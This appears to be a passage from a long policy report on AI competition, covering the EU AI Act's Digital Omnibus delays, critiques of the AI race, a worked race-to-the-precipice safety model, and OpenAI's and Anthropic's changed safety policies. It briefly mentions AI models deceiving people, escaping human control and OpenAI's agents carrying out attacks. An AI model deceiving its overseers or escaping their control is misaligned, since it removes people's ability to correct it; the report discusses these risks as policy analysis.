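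Some Chinese scientists take the most extreme AI risks seriously, including two leaders of the country's AI safety institute. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and Yi Zeng signed the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI quotes Zeng's more recent view that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, but neither his warnings nor Yao's oblige companies to test for deception.

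American companies publish more about their tests, but those tests haven't prevented serious incidents, including with OpenAI's agents. Chinese developers may also test more than they publish, since the filing rules require them to give security assessments to the regulator. Outsiders can't check how much of that work concerns dangerous capabilities rather than forbidden political subjects.

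## The European Union's case: from rule-making to competitiveness

The European Union first tried to lead in AI by regulating it. Foreign companies want access to its large market, so it hoped that rules written in Brussels would spread to the rest of the world. Since 2024 its leaders have increasingly worried that this influence won't last if nearly all the technology comes from abroad. They have invested heavily in AI and postponed parts of the AI Act, but they have kept most of the law.

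### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this influence the "Brussels effect". Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the EU requires it to check the software for bias. The company could sell a checked version in Europe and a cheaper, unchecked one everywhere else. But if two versions cost more to maintain than one, it will sell the checked version everywhere, even where no law requires the check. Some governments also copy European laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems.

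The EU hopes the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did, according to the Council of the EU's official guide, *Artificial intelligence act*.

The effect is weaker when a company can afford to leave Europe or can easily treat Europeans differently, as AI companies often can by switching off a feature for European users. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Rules about how developers train a frontier model are more likely to spread, because hardly anyone would pay to train a second model just for Europe.

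### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | A ban, with a few exceptions |
| High | Software that screens job applicants or loan applications, AI in medical devices | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
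| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new |

General-purpose models have their own rules, because the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping human control. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

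The Act applies to European companies and to foreign companies that sell in the EU. It exempts research and development before release, and AI made exclusively for military use. The argument that Europe will fall behind on security is therefore a poor objection to most of the Act, which doesn't limit how quickly armies can adopt military AI or require laboratories to get a licence to train a model. The argument that Europe will fall behind economically is more relevant, because the heaviest duties fall on companies that want to sell AI for sensitive uses.

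### Draghi's diagnosis

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He attributed most of Europe's growing productivity gap with the United States to technology. Only four of the world's 50 biggest technology companies were European, and American developers had built about 70% of the important AI models since 2017. Nearly 30% of the European startups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad.

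Draghi held regulation partly responsible. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A startup has to deal with many of them before it can sell across the continent. But he also blamed a fragmented single market, a shortage of capital for growing companies and weak links between universities and business. Most of his remedies involved more investment and closer integration. A year later he went further and called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI until their drawbacks were better understood.

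Bradford agrees that Europe is behind but thinks its digital laws are a minor cause. She points to much the same fragmented market and shortage of capital, and adds harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's failure to attract enough foreign talent. If she is right, postponing the AI Act leaves the main causes in place. (The section on whether regulation reduces competitiveness covers the studies that try to settle this.)

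### From Paris to the "AI continent"

At the Paris summit of February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe had already lost, saying that global leadership was "still up for grabs". This is the falling-behind argument made by a competitor that is already behind. She announced a large investment programme and promised to cut red tape. That week the Commission also announced plans to withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

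The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April. The Commission promised more computing power, better access to data, training for workers and faster adoption by industry, along with a help desk for companies confused by the AI Act. It wanted to make the law easier to follow but wasn't yet proposing to change the dates. As late as July 2025, a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay.

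### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration was meanwhile attacking European digital regulation as unfair to American companies. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines, and in August he also threatened to restrict chip exports. In Brussels that November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the United States.

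Most of this pressure concerned laws on online platforms and digital markets, although American officials also objected to the code of practice for general-purpose models. The pressure may have made European leaders more willing to loosen their rules, but it probably was not the main reason for the delay to the AI Act. The EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, which apply most directly to OpenAI, Google and other American developers, and a concession to Washington would probably have started with those duties.

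### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates and chose the Commission's two deadlines.

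They reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that reaching it took less than six months and that it left the Act's risk-based structure intact. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

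| Rules postponed | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for generators already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

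National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine began in August 2026 as planned.

Some high-risk duties were reduced as well as delayed. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI in machinery will mostly follow the safety law for machines, which the Commission must update by August 2028. Employers must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Some medium-sized companies get the simpler paperwork that the Act already offered to small ones.

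A company that sells AI in a sensitive field can decide for itself that its system isn't high-risk, but it has to register that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration, one of the biggest changes it wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Digital rights are on the chopping block in the European Commission's omnibus* objected that regulators would then have no way of knowing which companies had exempted themselves, which would put honest companies at a disadvantage. Lawmakers kept the registration, but companies no longer have to publish their reasons.

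### New bans and new powers

Lawmakers also banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They cover "nudification" apps, which are designed to undress people in photographs. They also cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it this way and its developer hasn't taken adequate precautions.

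A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too little time to judge a ban, but the EU will have to pursue websites that can move easily, and the size of its market gives it little leverage over operators who never intended to obey its laws.

The Commission's AI Office gained much stronger powers over large companies. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the biggest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand information and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The Omnibus therefore gave more time to the many companies that sell AI for particular uses, but tightened supervision of the few, mostly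 American, companies that build the underlying models.

### Who asked for the delay

The official reason for the delay was that preparations were behind schedule. Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write by August 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and many countries were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Of the 47 introductory paragraphs in which lawmakers explain the Omnibus, only one mentions competitiveness, in relation to companies subject to overlapping product rules. None mentions China or the United States.

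Companies and governments were more open about the rivalry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that this would show the world that Europe was serious about competitiveness. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a one-year delay.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by nine civil society groups including Amnesty International, describes intense pressure from industry and the German government to exempt industrial AI. Machinery became the main dispute in the final negotiations. The groups complain that the Commission relied heavily on meetings with industry and published no robust assessment of the law's likely effects.

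Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated in October 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The figures come from companies' own entries in the EU's register of lobbyists. They cover lobbying on every digital law, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act or how often their lobbyists mentioned China.

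Missing standards and lobbying could both have contributed to the delay. The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone rules that depend on them, but a much weaker reason to let companies keep their grounds for exempting themselves private, since they can publish those grounds without a technical standard.

### The case for the turn

Supporters of the new approach can argue that a continent without its own AI companies won't be able to enforce its values. A regulator's strongest threat is to keep a product off the market, which works for toys because parents can buy a different one. If European hospitals, banks and factories all ran on a few American models, banning one would do more immediate harm to Europeans than to its developer. The developer could use this as leverage in negotiations.

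Washington could also cut Europe off first. Under the American export controls of June 2026, Europeans lost access to two Anthropic models for 19 days and had no say in the decision. A European alternative would have made the loss less serious. This is the best argument for technological sovereignty, and it requires only that Europe have a model good enough to fall back on, not the world's best.

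Margrethe Vestager, who presented the AI Act in 2021 as the Commission's digital chief, now campaigns for more European computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that she, the economist Philippe Aghion and others want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 and believe it has one year to act. Someone can evidently support strict rules and also think Europe needs its own AI industry to make them effective.

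But the argument that Europe cannot fall behind supports investment much more than it supports delaying the high-risk rules. Postponing checks on hiring software won't give Europe a frontier model, and American companies that sell such software in Europe get the same extra time. The delay could still help European companies indirectly, because many of them build products on other companies' models and would have had to meet the rules before the standards were finished. That would have been hardest for startups.

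### The case against it

EDRi and its partners think the delay rewards lobbying. Suppose two companies sell hiring software. One spent money preparing for August 2026, while the other didn't prepare and lobbied for more time. The second company now has lower costs and the same legal rights. More companies will copy it before the next deadline, and EDRi warns that they will treat the period after a law passes as a second chance to fight it. The groups expect industry to try the same with data protection rules, which the Commission also wants to simplify.

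They also deny that the delay provides legal certainty. Companies still have to prepare, but they now know that lawmakers may change a date days before it arrives. EDRi would have preferred earlier guidance and better-funded regulators. Supporters of the delay can answer that a fixed date in 2027 is clearer than a duty in 2026 with no standards to explain it. That reply is fair if the standards are ready by then and lawmakers keep to the date, but another postponement would prove EDRi right.

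The delay also gives companies a reason to release systems before the high-risk rules start, because a system already on the market by then doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same tool for years without meeting the rules. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to use it. During that time, people who lose a job or a loan because of a badly designed system will have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

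Liberties, a civil liberties group, predicted that the Omnibus would significantly weaken the EU's position as a leader in technology regulation, and other governments may hesitate to copy a law that the EU itself keeps postponing. But the amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models and added two bans, so EDRi overstates the problem when it accuses the EU of championing a race to the bottom. Liberties' warning that delayed enforcement would help people spread disinformation before elections is also less convincing now that the duty to label deepfakes has begun on time.

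### Dublin and the next deadline

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. A note prepared for the meeting listed Europe's reliance on foreign computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). The people who briefed the leaders included Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026).

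The leaders mostly discussed how to catch up. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs their meetings, wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer critical dependencies. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for technological sovereignty, including seven very large computing centres. French President Emmanuel Macron asked for faster decisions and said European AI companies should be able to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. Costa also stressed supervision and international cooperation. The leaders will discuss AI again in February 2027. France had signed the Paris Call, a set of voluntary safety promises, four days before the meeting.

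On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave von der Leyen a plan to speed up AI adoption in industry. Snabe used to run the German software company SAP and has chaired the board of Siemens, so he knows the companies that might benefit. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the plan as a non-binding roadmap and reports his view that Europe can beat the United States and China in industrial AI. The plan has the same 15% target for computing capacity as Vestager's group and focuses on fields such as health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026)). Leading in industrial AI is a more realistic goal than overtaking OpenAI, because Europe already has the factories, engineers and customers.

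Snabe also warned that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A deadline that short makes sense if manufacturers are about to commit to foreign suppliers for many years. If they can still switch later, Europe would lose some growth from a slower start but wouldn't be shut out. Snabe's 12 months end just as the postponed rules on hiring, credit and policing are due to start, so supporters of another delay can cite his warning.

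## The case that racing is itself the danger

Some researchers and campaigners think the AI race is itself the main threat, while American, Chinese and European leaders mostly treat it as a fact their countries have to accept. The critics argue that talk of a race encourages governments to start one, and that developers in a close race will cut back on safety even if all of them would rather be careful.

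### How talk of a race can create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both an actual AI race and the habit of describing AI development as one. A race rewards developers for cutting corners on safety and governance, and it makes conflict between countries more likely. Describing AI development as a race can help start one. If American officials keep telling one another that China is racing, they will fund a race of their own, and Chinese officials will then be right to say that the Americans are racing.

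The two Cambridge researchers acknowledged that the language also reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical, arguing that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence. Chan drew a similar conclusion about Chinese policy, although several Chinese companies are clearly trying to reach the frontier.

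American technology companies have also promoted the story. Transformer describes newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings that promoted it, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who was arguing against AI safety regulation when he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

In 2026 Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project published a series of essays on the arms-race framing. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. This is plausible but hard to test, because a race between the United States and China in 2030 could mean either that the framing caused it or that the framing was right all along. Older rivalries are better evidence, because governments have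 since opened their archives.

### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" and accused the government of letting the country fall behind. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Historians now think the Soviets had about four, at a time when the United States already had dozens.

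The correction didn't end the race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles too, the kind of large force Americans had feared before it existed. The false alarm was only one of several causes, since Soviet leaders had also seen in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 what they could lose by being weaker.

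The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could build, and politicians too easily took it as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build. The same confusion is possible with AI. China could devote far more of its computing power to superintelligence than it does, so a forecast based on its capacity would be more alarming than one based on its current policy.

In other respects the comparison is weak. Nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles in 1958, but anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, and the best Chinese models really are close to the American ones. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, smuggled chips and military systems, so another false alarm like the missile gap is most likely in those areas.

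### How much depends on being first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question a different assumption, that whoever builds the most powerful AI will quickly transform society with it. They call this view technological determinism and find it among AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI because they expect so much of it. The three researchers also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations change slowly and that this will limit how fast AI changes society.

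Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to know how to make the trials faster and more efficient, which a better model doesn't do by itself.

If they are right, the first premise of the falling-behind argument is weaker. A six-month lead in models gives little advantage to a country whose hospitals need five years to adopt them. The same reasoning also weakens the case for relying mainly on a slowdown for safety. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to be widely available, so they would put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

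Some uses of AI don't have to wait for slow institutions. Hacking agents can be deployed without anything like a clinical trial, and AI that improves itself would do most of its work inside a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously but doubt that it is close. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They disagree with Amodei largely about how much of AI research is open-ended.

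### Self-defeating races

Other critics accept that superintelligence would be as powerful as its advocates expect, and argue that this makes racing worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that under them a race could provoke a war, as Bauschard also feared. They add that a race would make people more likely to lose control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

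This changes the prisoner's dilemma that the falling-behind argument began with. In that table, a country earned 4 by racing alone and 3 if both sides held back. If racing alone risks war or a loss of control, those two payoffs should be swapped. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. Each side now prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but it still does better by racing if it expects the other to race (2 instead of 0). Restraint is therefore no longer naive in itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma, and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

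Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to shorten the time for alignment work, draw money and staff away from safety, and make developers more secretive, so that the public can't properly debate the risks. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one project's failure can harm everyone, the outcome for all may depend on the least careful project.

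### A race between two teams

The best-known mathematical version of the argument is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

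The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

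1. The follower starts Δ behind, so it can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does so, its AI succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e*, for an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

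The highest *s* the leader can choose and still win is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*. The leader wins at that level because the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether or not it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 0.6 |

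When the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum, the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would take almost any risk to win. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. Reducing enmity to 0.4 makes defeat bearable for the follower and lets the leader raise its safety to 0.5. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the follower would have to accept so much extra risk to overtake the leader that it prefers to let a completely safe leader win.

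Both teams in this model want to avoid a disaster, and neither is reckless. The leader knowingly takes an 80% risk because the alternative is losing to a team it hates.

### A larger lead or less hostility

The formula supports both widening the lead and reducing enmity, two policies that often conflict. Starting from the 80% risk, doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and so does halving enmity to 0.5. Amodei can cite the model to support a wider American lead, and people who want better relations with China can cite it to support reducing hostility. A lead larger than *e* adds no further safety, which is an argument against widening it indefinitely.

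A policy's effects on the lead and on enmity can cancel out. If chip controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging into joint projects. But if sharing cuts enmity from 0.4 to 0.2 and the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, safety is again 0.5. The model alone can't show whether export controls make the world safer, because that depends on how much China resents them and how much they slow China down.

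The leading company also has more than one follower, including close American competitors, and the same inequality applies to each. Suppose the leader is 0.05 ahead of an American competitor with enmity 0.1, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one with enmity 1. The American competitor would allow it a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese one would allow only 0.2. A distant rival can therefore constrain the leader more than a close one if the enmity is great enough. With different numbers, the American competitor would be the constraint, and a larger lead over China would not let the leader choose a higher safety level.

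### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The most surprising result concerns information. Take two teams with maximum enmity, and suppose that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as anything a team could gain by giving up all its safety. From the formulas in the paper, the chance of disaster is

- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
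- 42% if every team knows everyone's.

A team that doesn't know where it stands would have to give up a definite amount of safety for a small and uncertain improvement in its chance of winning, while a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. Under full information, when every team knows how all the teams compare, the leader cuts its safety whenever the second team is close behind. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk under full information from 42% to 67%.

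In this model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Full information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capability differences of at most 0.5, the risk is 67% if both teams know everything and 78% if each knows only about itself.

This counts against public leaderboards, which show developers how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model of the race also leaves out regulators, who need to know what AI systems can do.

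The model also assumes that the teams' information is always correct. A leader that is 0.4 ahead and faces enmity of 0.4 could be completely safe, but if it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it will unnecessarily accept a 50% risk of disaster. The missile gap was the same kind of mistake. The possibility of such errors is a good reason to measure rivals carefully, despite the model's result on information.

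### What the model leaves out

The formula is exact only because its assumptions are so simple. The model assumes that a single race ends with a single winner, that every team faces the same enmity, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Δ is measured in units of safety, so nobody can put Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months into the formula. The model also assumes that safety measures always slow a team down. If a careful company attracts better engineers or more customers, some safety measures could help it win.

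Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe applied race models to rivalry between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single decision with a number of development rounds. Safe developers pay an extra cost in each round and advance at normal speed, while unsafe ones advance faster but risk a setback. When the goal is near, developers who ignore safety tend to win and leave society worse off. When it is distant, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions. A rule that suits a race to AGI within two years could therefore be wrong for slow progress in medical software.

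Experiments can test whether people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe option immediately brought faster progress and more money, but participants who kept choosing it built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. Participants tended to stick with their early choices, and they also responded to their opponents' choices and to the fear of falling behind.

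A laboratory game is very different from a company with thousands of employees and a legal department. However, the participants bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas an AI developer can pass much of the harm on to people outside the company, which gives it less reason to be careful.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Companies rarely reveal how much safety they have given up, but they publish their safety policies and explain why they change them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

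Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety slightly in response to the others, until nobody gains by going further. OpenAI's own policy already allowed it to take the first step by reducing its safety in response to a competitor.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions for adjusting the company's requirements. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making the adjustment, and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards. If two companies both kept the promise to stay safer than the other, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But a company can keep this promise and still have poor safeguards,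 because the standard falls with the least careful competitor.

The clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure from competitors, which is weaker evidence than an actual reduction would be. OpenAI might also have a good reason to use the clause. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, withholding it from OpenAI's customers protects few people. This reason is stronger for a chatbot that answers questions about viruses than for a model that might escape control, since a second uncontrolled model adds a new danger.

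### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic provides stronger evidence. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February.

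Anthropic said the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the new policy allowed more flexible responses than a promise to stop at a fixed threshold. The policy requires a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks blaming competitive pressure alone is an oversimplification, but not wrong. He reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

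The company also argued on safety grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that binds itself in advance, but their payoffs can be used to examine this argument. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader competes by cutting its safety to 0.2. If it instead promises complete safety and keeps its word, the follower wins by cutting its own safety to slightly below 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%, but the leader is worse off, so it has a selfish reason not to make the promise.

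Anthropic's argument is stronger when there are more competitors. Suppose there is a third team, just as hostile, that is only 0.05 behind the second. If the leader drops out, these two race each other, and the winner can have a safety level of only 0.05. The chance of disaster rises from 80% to 95%. Whether a pause makes the world safer depends on who is left and how close together they are. Anthropic has several close competitors, so its worry is reasonable, but the same reasoning would also excuse each of them for racing.

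### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signers accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three main charges:

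- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its commitment to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The share sale raised over $81 billion, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

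The signers are varied enough that it is hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but they want different things. Soares wants to prevent the race to superintelligence, while Verdon wants AI to advance faster. Some signers run AI companies or promote open-weight models, and could be hurt by the rules that Anthropic supports. The signers write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Their complaint is mostly about hypocrisy, and they don't try to show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than OpenAI's.

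Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after a researcher resigned and said it was "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Both sides could be right, because Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

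The lobbying charge follows a leak in October, when the press obtained a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft turned proposals the company had been making for months into bill text and left out newer ideas, such as pacing, that it was still working out how to put into law. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the first draft a company circulates shows Congress what it is asking for, so Anthropic was starting from a weak offer.

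At the end of November, Amodei addressed the broader complaint that Anthropic was racing. He wrote that his "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and that the company had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also accepted that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

### When competition makes companies safer

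The best evidence for Amodei's view is that competitors have copied one another's safety policies. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their own frameworks within a year. Staff and customers could then compare the frameworks, and a developer without one looked careless. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

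The laws matter because companies that copy each other's voluntary safety commitments can also copy each other in dropping them. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause by revising a company policy, but OpenAI can't opt out of Californian law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its safety practices met the new requirements in California and Europe. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices, including some that go beyond what the law requires.

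Embedded evaluators may be another example. OpenAI promised to admit them soon after Anthropic did, but it might have done so anyway after its agents' attacks. Amodei's account of how recruits spread good practices draws on what he has seen across thousands of candidates, but he is describing the success of his own strategy, and outsiders can't tell which practices the other companies would have adopted anyway.

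Publishing a framework or giving a few evaluators access takes little time away from training a model. Stopping training can make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic dropped its promise to do that. Competition seems to encourage safety measures that take little time or attract staff, and to discourage those that cause long delays. Much better evidence for a race to the top would be OpenAI or Google matching Anthropic's six-week training delay without a law requiring it.

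## How large the gap is and what a lead is worth

The falling-behind argument holds only if a rival is close enough to take the lead and the lead is worth having. American models are ahead of Chinese ones on all the main overall measures, but estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to about nine months. The tests differ, and the gap itself changed a good deal during 2026.

### Four measurements

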